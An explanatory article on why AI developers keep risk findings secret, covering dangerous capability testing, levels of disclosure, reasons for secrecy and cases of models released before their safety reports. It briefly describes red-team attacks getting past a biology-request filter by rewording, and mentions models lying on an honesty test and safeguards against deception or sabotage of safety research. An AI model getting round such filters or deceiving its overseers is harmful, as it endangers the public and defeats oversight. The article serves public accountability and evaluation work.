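# Secret risk findings about consumer AI products and democratic accountability

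## What is a risk finding about an AI product, and who gets to see it?

Consumer AI products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok answer questions, write text and computer code, and increasingly carry out tasks for their users. They run on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers, hired specialists and government institutes test these models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. A risk finding is a test result that shows a model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous, or that shows how well a product's safeguards hold. Some findings appear in public documents, while others stay inside the company, go to officials in confidence or fall under secrecy law. Critics argue that this leaves voters, regulators and users to make decisions about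 a mass-market product without knowing what insiders know about its dangers. Defenders of secrecy answer that publishing findings can help people who want to do harm.

OpenAI, Google and Meta have each reported at least a billion users for an AI product, by their own counts. OpenAI announced on 29 September 2026 that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ in *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 compiled the company's earlier figures in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026): 100 million in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025, and more than 900 million in February 2026. Google claims a billion monthly users for its Gemini app, and Meta claimed more than a billion for its assistant in autumn 2025. The Polish broadcaster TVN24 cautions in *Globalny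 fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* that monthly and weekly counts are not directly comparable.

### How a test produces a finding

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can help someone cause serious harm. Suppose a company called Brindle (the company, its chatbot and all its numbers are fictitious) is about to release a chatbot built on a new model. Its safety team worries about a beginner with bad intentions who knows a little biology. Laboratory work often goes wrong, and the team assumes that most amateurs fail because they don't know how to fix the problems. It wants to know whether the model can supply that skill.

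The team won't make a weapon to find out, so it uses a substitute task of 48 multiple-choice questions in which the model must pick the cause of a failed experiment. The team then works to get the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. It tries different prompts, adds tools, and uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, which answers any request, however harmful. A model that refuses to answer will score badly even if it knows the answers, and somebody may later find a way round the refusals. In this case the model scores 71 per cent.

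That number means little by itself, so before the test the team set a threshold of 60 per cent. Science undergraduates get that score, and a model that did worse would hardly help anyone in a real laboratory. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, uses the same threshold in a sample answer for developers. In that sample, a score below 60 per cent is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, while a score above it is weaker evidence that the model has it and a reason to test further, since a multiple-choice quiz is probably much easier than helping with real experiments.

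Brindle then has to decide whether to release its chatbot. Companies write thresholds into their safety frameworks that, as the industry body Frontier Model Forum describes them, specify when a model's abilities may call for more scrutiny or stronger safeguards. Brindle goes ahead with the chatbot but adds a filter for dangerous biology requests and pays an outside firm to attack the filter. The firm gets through in 3 of 50 attempts by wording the request in a particular way. Brindle fixes the flaw and releases the product.

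Brindle's quiz is also a fairly old-fashioned test. OpenAI noted in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. A model that can operate software on its own needs to be tested with a task, such as breaking into a practice network, which takes far more words to describe to an outsider than a quiz.

Like Brindle, real developers run some tests themselves and bring in other people for the rest. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists outside tests of its GPT-5 model for, among other things, offensive cyber skills, deception and the planning of laboratory work. Sometimes outsiders only review the method. To find out how dangerous a hostile user could make gpt-oss, a model anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI ran the experiments itself and asked external experts to review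 them, because few organisations beyond the large AI companies have the infrastructure to run them. OpenAI also works with two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI (called CAISI until autumn 2026).

AI test scores nevertheless rarely come from more than one source. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 100,000 published results on 5,816 models. For 98.2 per cent of the pairings of a model with a benchmark (a standard test), only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations reported the same measure, the figures differed by more than the study's 5 per cent limit in about half of cases. The study covers AI benchmarks in general, so its percentages may not carry over to tests for dangerous abilities, but it gives little reason to treat a score reported only by a company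 as settled.

### From the test to the system card

When developers make a risk finding public, they usually do so in a system card, the document published with a model to report its safety tests. Some firms call it a "model card", and "safety report" is the general term. A finding can drop out at several points between the test and the system card.

Outside evaluators who work with OpenAI sign non-disclosure agreements before they have any results. Excerpts that the company has published show that these contracts treat the evaluator's own work product, the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement as confidential. Evaluators may use their results for research and academic publication only if they first submit the text to OpenAI and get its written approval. In one excerpt, the duty of confidence ends after two years, except for trade secrets (commercially valuable confidential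 information that the law protects), which stay covered for as long as they remain trade secrets. That excerpt also exempts academic work on the version of a model that the public can use. The exemption doesn't cover versions without safeguards, which the public can't use and which often provide the best evidence about a model's underlying abilities.

OpenAI gives confidentiality and factual accuracy as the reasons for its review, and says that no payment depends on a test's result. Several reports have come out after such a review, including one on GPT-5 by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. OpenAI mentions no case in which it refused approval, but the contract terms would probably stop an evaluator from disclosing a refusal.

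Findings can also be left out later, when the developer writes the system card. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) collects companies' answers to questions about their safety practices. OpenAI answered that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves the choice with OpenAI. Another answer in the survey withholds the testers' names. Developers can also choose which of their own test runs to report. McCaslin and colleagues warn of reports that give results only for a model with its safeguards on, which makes it look less dangerous than it may prove once users learn to get past them.

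Developers may also redact a report, removing passages before its release. McCaslin and colleagues accept this for hazardous material and suggest a way to limit the loss of information. The developer could remove the name of a virus from a sample question, for example, give the full details to an independent body such as an AI security institute, and print that body's statement about them in the report. Readers can at least see that something is missing when a line is blacked out, but they cannot see that a test was left out entirely.

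### Who controls a withheld finding

Secrecy about AI risks comes in three kinds, and a different party controls disclosure in each. Under commercial secrecy, the company decides. Trade secret law and contracts like OpenAI's help it keep findings secret, but it can publish them at any time.

Companies can share risk findings with governments confidentially. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), several developers already give many details of their tests to outside bodies such as the national institutes. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti would like a wider group of experts to see them. Officials who have these details can ask the company informed questions, but the public doesn't learn them unless the officials or the company decide to disclose them.

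Classification is a government's legal restriction of information to people with security clearance, on national security grounds. The government decides what to classify, and a company could break the law by publishing it. Classification enters AI testing because governments know things about weapons that software companies do not. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessors particularly useful in classified areas, where a developer may lack the necessary data or expertise.

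One finding can involve all of these at once. If a state weapons laboratory had written Brindle's 48 questions, the questions might be classified, a ministry might hold the score in confidence, and the filter's design might be a trade secret.

### Five levels of disclosure

Risk findings are seldom completely secret. A reader may know only that a company tested for biological risk, or may know everything except the name of the virus. The table divides disclosure into five levels, each of which adds to the one above it.

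| Level | What it contains in Brindle's case | Who typically learns it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. That a test took place | Brindle tested the model's biology skills before release | Anyone, if the system card mentions the test |
| 2. The verdict against the threshold | The model crossed the line at which Brindle requires extra safeguards | Anyone, if Brindle publishes its conclusion |
| 3. The scores | 71 per cent, against 60 for undergraduates; 3 of 50 attacks got past the filter | Readers of a detailed system card; outside evaluators; government institutes |
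| 4. The method | Who wrote the 48 questions, a redacted sample, the prompts and tools, the use of a helpful-only version | The public in outline; evaluators and institutes in more depth |
| 5. The hazardous detail itself | The full questions and answers, and the wording that defeated the filter | A few Brindle staff, the firm that found the wording, perhaps a security agency |

At level 1 a citizen can do little except ask for the result. At level 2 a citizen can see that the company took the result seriously, but has to trust its choice of threshold. Level 3 looks like hard evidence but can mislead badly without level 4. For example, OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave o3 and the earlier o1 the same score, 59 per cent, on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. This suggested that o3 was no more dangerous than o1. OpenAI had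 used a format in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, ran both models in a harder format, where the model must pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. SecureBio published its preference for the harder format only after the o3 report was out, so the difference is not evidence of bad faith. Still, only a reader who knew which format OpenAI had used and understood its effect could have suspected that the tie was an artefact.

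Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro had a different gap. It compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, which made the results look much more serious. They found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level on the other three, although one of the human scores came from a harder version of the test.

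Both cases come from Reed and colleagues' check of three reports, on o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4, against the STREAM standard. The reports were among the most detailed of spring 2025, but all three failed to meet the same seven criteria, including a sample question and a full account of elicitation. Even these reports therefore gave readers only level 3 and small parts of level 4. System cards published since may be fuller.

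The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, sorts findings by who should see them in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). The research question, broad method and main results go in a public tier. Detailed methods and full descriptions of a threat go to trusted researchers, other developers and government agencies. Specific weaknesses stay private until the developer has repaired them, or for a set time such as 12 months. The scheme aims to limit information hazards, which are true pieces of information whose spread can enable harm.

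Under this scheme, the result affects how much the public sees. If a test indicates that a model lacks a dangerous ability, some experts want more openness than usual so that others can check the claim. If the model has crossed a threshold, researchers may choose to publish little beyond the overall risk level. If Brindle's model had scored 52 per cent, the public might have read about the questions, the baseline and the prompts. At 71 per cent, the public might see only levels 1 and 2. There is a decent reason for this, since an account of a model's failures teaches an attacker very little, but it also means the public may know least when it has the most at stake.

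### From seeing to holding to account

People who can see a finding may still be unable to act on it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the European Union, the public administration scholar Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct, a forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences need not be legal and can include a ruined reputation, and the forum can be journalists as well as a court or parliament. Bovens does not accept transparency as a substitute, because information released to the public may not be scrutinized by anyone in particular.

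A voluntary system card does not meet that standard, because Brindle decides how much to explain. An institute that receives the scores in confidence can ask good questions, but the answers have little effect if it has no say over the release and may not speak publicly. A journalist can seriously damage Brindle's reputation, but one limited to level 2 has little to ask about.

Critics of secrecy say it does three kinds of harm. The first is to public debate, because people cannot argue sensibly about how strictly to govern a technology without evidence of its dangers. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, a 2025 opinion piece, warns that a model able to produce bioweapons could reach the market without the public or politicians knowing, and quotes the policy researcher Peter Wildeford's complaint that AI companies "do the homework and grade the homework". The piece documents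 no such release, and it is unclear whether most voters would use scores and methods if they had them.

The legitimacy of regulation is also in dispute. When an agency restricts or allows a product based on evidence it will not disclose, it asks everyone affected to trust it. Whether that is acceptable may depend on who else has checked the evidence.

The remaining charge concerns informed consent, the idea that people can accept a risk only if they have some understanding of it. Someone who clicks "agree" on Brindle's terms of service has not heard about the 71 per cent or the three attacks that got through. And if a user of the chatbot started an outbreak, many of the people who fell ill would never have used it.

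## Why would anyone keep such findings secret?

Brindle could give honest reasons for keeping parts of its biology test secret. Publication might help an attacker, spoil the test for the next model, give a competitor useful work or reveal what a government knows about weapons. It might also frighten people, or lead to lawsuits against a company that had looked harder for problems than its rivals. But a reason to hide a question's wording may not justify hiding the score. The table lists each reason against the five levels of disclosure, which are the fact that a test took place (level 1), the verdict (2), the scores (3), the method (4) and the hazardous detail (5).

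| Reason for secrecy | What it can justify withholding | What the company could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Help to attackers | Level 5 and parts of level 4; levels 2 and 3 while a weakness remains open | Scores, verdict and a redacted sample question |
| Spoiling the test | The questions and answers (level 5), even harmless ones | The design of the test, scores and verdict |
| Sensitive ways of drawing out dangerous behaviour | Parts of level 4 | The general kind of method and how hard the testers tried |
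| Trade secrets | Parts of level 4 | Scores and verdict |
| Government sources | Level 5, most of level 4, sometimes the exact subject of the test | The broad subject and the verdict |
| Panic, or punishment for candour | Names and private discussions | All five levels, as far as the other reasons allow |

### Information that helps an attacker

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) counts even the possible spread of a harmful truth as an information hazard, and the information need not be a set of instructions. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. For example, the idea of a fission bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared team needs. An attention hazard can come from facts that are already public, because pointing out the most promising one saves an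 attacker the trouble of searching.

Most of what a biology test could leak is data, which belongs to level 5. McCaslin and colleagues give as examples detailed information on acquiring chemical or biological weapons, on the critical steps of an attack, and on little-known facts about particular pathogens. While drafting their reporting standard, they consulted biosecurity experts and people familiar with testing at the large AI companies, and they changed or dropped every criterion these advisers flagged as sensitive. The remaining criteria still ask for the number of questions, the scores, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and an overall conclusion about risk. These advisers had good reason to worry about attackers, yet they apparently saw no general danger in levels 2 and 3, although the standard covers only chemistry and biology and lets developers withhold anything else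 they think dangerous if an independent body vouches for the decision.

Redaction also removes less useful information than one might expect. The standard includes an invented sample question about modifying a pathogen, with the pathogen's name and some 600 words of laboratory steps blacked out. Readers can still see what kind of task the model was given and that the question ranked in the 54th percentile for difficulty.

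In cyber security, unlike in biology, many findings need to stay secret only for a limited time. A test may reveal a flaw in software that thousands of organisations run, and publishing the details before the flaw is fixed would help attackers more than anyone else. Afterwards, the same details can help defenders. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) compared disclosure about AI risks to the older practice of reporting software flaws. They favoured sharing high-level insights widely and limiting detailed scenarios and parameters to trusted technical bodies.

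### Questions that leak into training data

Companies train language models on much of the internet. If a test's questions and answers are online, a model may memorise them, and its score then measures memory. Truong, Wang and colleagues call this contamination in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* They cite a small check in which OpenAI's GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming contest and none of ten recent ones. Even a private test can leak the first time someone uses it on a commercial model, because the tester has to send the model the questions and the company that runs it may log them.

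Truong and colleagues therefore separate a test's content from its design. They would keep the content, including the questions and answers, private and renew it often. They would publish the whole design, which covers what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology does roughly this when it tests face recognition software. It often keeps its test images secret even after an evaluation ends, but it publishes detailed reports that rank vendors and analyse errors, including demographic bias. People who favour full openness reply that testers should continually add new questions instead of hiding old ones.

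The argument supports keeping the questions secret but not the scores, since nobody can train a model to pass a test by reading that an earlier model got 71 per cent. It also fits Brindle's case imperfectly, because Truong and colleagues worry mainly about developers who game other people's tests, whereas Brindle commissioned its own 48 questions and already has them. Hiding the questions from the public prevents accidental leaks but doesn't stop Brindle from training its model on them. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, describes a better arrangement, in which the outside tester cannot see the model's inner workings and the developer cannot see which tests the outsider runs.

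Truong and colleagues also count scoring thresholds as content and would hide them. That would be a drawback here, because readers of Brindle's system card would see the 71 per cent without the 60 per cent threshold needed to interpret it.

### Methods that bring out the worst in a model

Testers who want to know how dangerous a model can become must try to make it dangerous, and a full account of how they did it could help others do the same. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, a company or country that discovers a global risk of criminal misuse may have an interest in warning others, including competitors, so that they can limit the risk, but methods for eliciting more dangerous abilities "could be sensitive to share". On this view, the knowledge that a model is dangerous should be shared more widely than the technique used to elicit the danger. The passage is about warning other developers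 and states, however, and leaves open what the public should learn.

A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard, which is hard to judge when their methods are secret. If the details are hazardous, Brindle could name the general type of method and have an outside body confirm that the testers made a serious effort.

### Competitors

A company also has lawful commercial reasons for silence. Bostrom treats the loss of intellectual property to a rival as an information hazard, though the firm bears the harm. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that details of the training data help evaluators infer what dangerous abilities a model may have learned, but that sharing them increases the risk to intellectual property and security. The same trade-off applies to a model's standing instructions and to the software that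 lets it act as an agent. All of this is level 4 material. Disclosing that Brindle's model crossed a biology threshold would not show a rival how to build it.

Some people in AI safety have had a different worry about competition, namely that evidence of what models can do attracts investment and speeds up the whole field. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, a 2023 post by a supporter of the testing group ARC Evals, accepts that this happens but argues that the effect is small, because the developers pushing hardest for progress already know what their models can do. Published results therefore mostly inform outsiders, including policymakers. The post estimates that the benefits of sharing are five to ten times the harm from acceleration, but describes this figure as a wild guess.

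Companies nevertheless invoke commercial confidentiality well above level 4. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy for a model that poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The developer "aims" to share relevant information with the authorities, subject to "considerations around proprietary and sensitive information", and what it shares "may" include test results. The review found no commitment to publish evaluation reports when the company releases a model. Under such a policy, a trade secret claim could keep even the verdict from the public, though it is hard to see which trade secret the verdict would reveal.

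### Government sources, panic and candour

Test questions written by a state weapons laboratory may reveal what the laboratory knows about weapons and which routes to a weapon it fears most. That is a strong reason to restrict level 5 and most of level 4 to people with security clearance. Sometimes even the exact subject of a test is revealing, and the developer may then have to describe it only as "a biological test". But officials can overstate such dangers. Bostrom quotes the essayist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to classified information is the chief source of power for many insiders, so it is unsurprising that they see publication as a threat.

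If fear of panic justified secrecy, it would justify hiding the verdict first, because the verdict is what frightens people. A bare statement that a chatbot "crossed the biological risk threshold" is probably more frightening than the same statement published with the score, the baseline and the safeguards. Bostrom notes that partial information is sometimes the danger, and that providing more can then be the best response.

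The fear of being punished for candour is better founded. Suppose Brindle tests carefully and publishes its 71 per cent, while a competitor runs no test. Brindle gets bad press and perhaps lawsuits, and the competitor appears safer. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, actors without liability protection may have strong reasons to suppress information that would improve everyone's awareness of risk. At its extreme, this incentive leads to level 1, because Brindle's safest legal option would be never to run the test. However, the unfairness comes from uneven disclosure, and either legal protection for honest reporting or a duty on every developer to report would remove it without hiding anything from the public.

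Secrecy may also protect candour inside the company. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's monetary policy committee, which found evidence that publishing detailed transcripts stifled dissent and seemed to lower the quality of debate. Safety staff might likewise hesitate to object to a release if their words would appear in a system card. That supports keeping names and minutes private, but Brindle could still report that its staff disagreed about the result, as McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to do.

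### Can secrecy about the verdict be justified?

The best argument for keeping a verdict secret combines attention hazards with unrepaired weaknesses. Even if it reveals no method, a verdict can direct an adversary to a product whose weaknesses have not been fixed. Bostrom observes that an adversary faces "a vast search task" in finding the most effective way to do harm. Suppose someone wants a chatbot's help with a weapon and has ten to choose from. If each serious attempt carries a 10 per cent chance that the company notices and reports him, trying all ten carries about a 65 per cent chance that at least one does (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If he learns from a system card which product has the ability he needs, he can make one attempt, at a 10 per cent risk.

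The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is real. How much it matters depends on what the attacker already knows. Companies advertise their models' abilities, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that good evaluation results help them to market their products. If public rankings have already narrowed his choice to three products, his risk without the verdict is 27 per cent, so the verdict lowers it from 27 to 10 instead of from 65 to 10. The flagged product may also be his worst choice if safeguards work and are in place before the verdict comes out, because crossing a threshold obliges a company like Brindle to add them.

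Publishing a verdict on the safeguards is more dangerous. If Brindle had announced that an outside firm could get past its filter before it fixed the flaw, attackers would have known that persistence would work. Secrecy about levels 2 and 3 is therefore justified until Brindle fixes the flaw. If no fix is possible, Brindle is selling a product whose safeguards it knows to be broken, and the danger used to justify secrecy is a reason to withdraw the product. A model that people have downloaded can't be withdrawn, so the verdict has to come before its release.

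Publishing only good results also tends to reveal the bad ones. If Brindle publishes a verdict whenever a model passes, attackers will read a missing verdict as a failure. To hide one bad result, the company would have to stop publishing good ones too. Bostrom warns that attempts at suppression often backfire, and gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

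At level 1 there is almost no case for secrecy. The exception is a test for a danger that nobody outside has thought of, where naming the subject would be an idea hazard, but a broader label would solve that. Hiding the number of tests can mislead people, as Truong and colleagues show with an example from ordinary benchmarks. Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous chatbots, and published only the strongest result. People who saw that score could not have known about the others.

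### When "hazard" means embarrassment

Secrecy is strategic when a company or agency cites danger to the public but is protecting itself. Bostrom lists embarrassment among his hazards, and adds that damage to a firm's reputation can cost billions. Such damage would be a real harm to Brindle's shareholders, but the threat of it may be good for the public, since fear of a ruined reputation is part of what makes companies answer for their conduct. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, while many patients took on a serious heart risk.

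In the Transparency Index, companies scored 32 per cent on disclosure of risks, less than on disclosure of capabilities, and only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evaluations of how well their safeguards worked. Strategic secrecy would produce this pattern, though the danger of publishing some findings could explain part of the gap. That danger does not explain why companies often fail to say who helped them evaluate risk, because a tester's name is of little use to an attacker.

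Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, warns that an exception for hazardous information can become "a cover for selective opacity", and proposes a procedure to prevent it. For each restriction, a committee that includes an independent reviewer would complete a form with five parts:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible and how large the harm is
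- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it
- which level of disclosure applies
- when the committee will reconsider

A missing part would itself be a reason to refuse the restriction. The committee's members would sign a public log of the categories of material they had withheld, and a challenge would go to a new committee with at least half its members new to the case. Navaie argues that publishing the existence of a restriction and the basic reasons for it does not defeat the restriction. He compares this to drug companies, which publish trial protocols and data on side effects but keep their manufacturing routes secret.

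The scheme is a proposal for research papers, and no law requires companies to adopt it, but it suggests how an outsider can judge a company's secrecy without seeing the secret. If the hazard is real, a plausible attacker could exploit it, and the company withholds only the dangerous details. The company has also shown the material to someone independent and, if the risk extends beyond its own product, warned the others who need to know. A company fails this check if it withholds a test score because the test questions are dangerous, or if it keeps a repaired flaw secret indefinitely.

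A company may have a safety reason to disclose alarming results in less detail than reassuring ones, so unequal detail is not reliable evidence of dishonesty. The Frontier Model Forum's reporting scheme, for example, allows less detail when a model crosses a threshold, for reasons of safety. Motives can also be mixed. Until the repair, keeping Brindle's three successful attacks secret both withheld useful information from criminals and spared Brindle humiliation.

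## What happened when companies released models without safety reports?

In May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to tell the public more about the risks of their models. Within 14 months, OpenAI, Google and xAI had each released a major model before publishing a safety report on it. OpenAI and Google said that the release was experimental, that the model wasn't advanced enough to need a report, or that the report was on its way. xAI gave little explanation. None of the three argued that a report would help attackers or give away trade secrets.

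### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework setting out which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would test for them. The companies also said they would publicly report their models' capabilities and limitations, but the text set no deadline for these reports. A company could withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. It was then to share those details with trusted bodies such as its home government.

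Nobody could enforce these commitments, and there was already reason to doubt that companies would keep them. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Politico had reported a month earlier that three of four leading developers had yet to give the British testing institute the early access they had agreed to at the previous summit. Several of the same companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would publish reports on significant new models.

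The table gives the time between release and report in the main disputes that followed.

| Product | Release | Safety report | Gap | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days | Report to follow |
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days | Tested before launch |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | Experimental release |
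| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | No report | Not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days | Little or none |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, updated version (Google) | 12 February 2026 | 19 February 2026, for Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 days, if both ran on the same model | Earlier model's tests applied |

### GPT-4o and Deep Research

OpenAI released GPT-4o eight days before the Seoul announcement. At launch, it said the model scored no higher than "medium" in any of its four risk categories, but it did not publish the scores and methods until the system card came out 87 days later. Until then, the public had almost no way to check the company's conclusion.

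On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies hold substantial private information about the risks of their systems but have only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, and for an end to contracts that forbid criticism. In July, some OpenAI employees told *The Washington Post* that the company had compressed its tests for catastrophic risk into about a week to meet the GPT-4o launch date. OpenAI said it had cut no corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff.

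Five US senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to OpenAI on 22 July to ask how it would meet its voluntary safety commitments and whether it would let government agencies test its next model before release. The system card came out 17 days later. OpenAI had promised at launch to publish one, so the letter could at most have sped up its release.

OpenAI first released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, to subscribers paying $200 a month. It published the system card 23 days later, as it opened the product to cheaper subscriptions. Buyers might have wanted to know that, according to the card, several biology tests indicated OpenAI's models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Such help would have crossed the company's "high" threshold.

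### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the letter from Westminster

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. In early April, Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, said that Google had already tested the model for safety but considered the release experimental, and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. When she said this, anyone with a free Google account could already use it. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* on 9 April that critics thought Google had broken promises it made to the US government and at an international summit.

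The six-page card appeared a week after that article. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called it "meager". Peter Wildeford, the policy researcher, complained that it was sparse and had come weeks after the public got access to the model. Google published a fuller account of its dangerous capability evaluations later that spring.

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, organised an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that was released on 29 August 2025. Sixty British parliamentarians signed it, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. TIME reported that the signatories argued that releasing the model without details of its safety tests "sets a dangerous precedent". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of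 trust'* (Nolan, 2025) covered the letter the same day.

According to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025), the lawmakers wanted Google to clarify its commitments on deployment and on cooperation with government testing, and to publish a timeline for its safety evaluations. The page for PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 parliamentarians. In a statement there, Kidron said that voluntary promises work only if they are transparent, and that people need to know who tested a model. Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including UK AISI, had examined Gemini 2.5.

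Both sides could find support in the Seoul text. It set no deadline, and Google did eventually report. But the commitments would mean little if a company could offer a model to millions of people and delay its report by calling the release experimental.

### GPT-4.1, "not a frontier model"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, while Google's card was still missing. At first only developers could use it, through OpenAI's programming interface (Willison, 2025, *GPT-4.1*). An OpenAI spokesperson said there would be no system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that system cards are the industry's main tool for telling the public about its safety testing.

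OpenAI's argument was stronger than it may sound because the Seoul commitments define frontier AI as systems that match or exceed the most advanced models, and OpenAI released the more capable o3 two days later. It published o3's system card on the day of release, 16 April (OpenAI, 2025), which shows that the company could publish on time when it chose to.

In May, however, OpenAI put GPT-4.1 into ChatGPT. Subscribers got the full model and free users a smaller version, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model's safety considerations were substantial but different from those of a frontier model. OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT about nine months later, on 13 February 2026. The exemption depended on how the model compared with the best ones, not on how many people would use it. A weaker model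 in a mass-market chatbot may well expose more people to ordinary failures than a stronger one that only programmers can use.

### Grok 4 and the complaints from rival companies

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and a week later researchers at rival companies criticised it in public for publishing no safety report. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless". Marks conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems of their own, but said that they at least tested their models before release and wrote up the results. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had run dangerous capability evaluations on Grok 4. That told the public that tests had taken place and nothing about what they had found.

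Barak acknowledged that he worked for a competitor, and his employer had released GPT-4.1 without a system card three months earlier. But few outsiders knew better than these researchers how much work a safety report takes and whether xAI could have produced one.

xAI published its Grok 4 card on 20 August, along with a completed safety framework that was six months late by the count of Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks such promises, so hers is a campaigner's account. The framework barred the deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9 per cent. xAI answered that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy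 With Coding Model*, reported the same breach from the company's own documents. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit.

### Complaints under California's new law

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The Midas Project invoked the law within weeks.

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February and published a system card the same day. According to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, this was the first model the company treated as "High" in cyber security, though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards for a "High" model, to prevent it from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. Nolan (2026), in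 *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported OpenAI's reply that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI said its substitute tests showed no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, but admitted that it had no definitive test for it.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. That is a fair point about good practice, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke the law. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no outcome of the complaint appears to be public.

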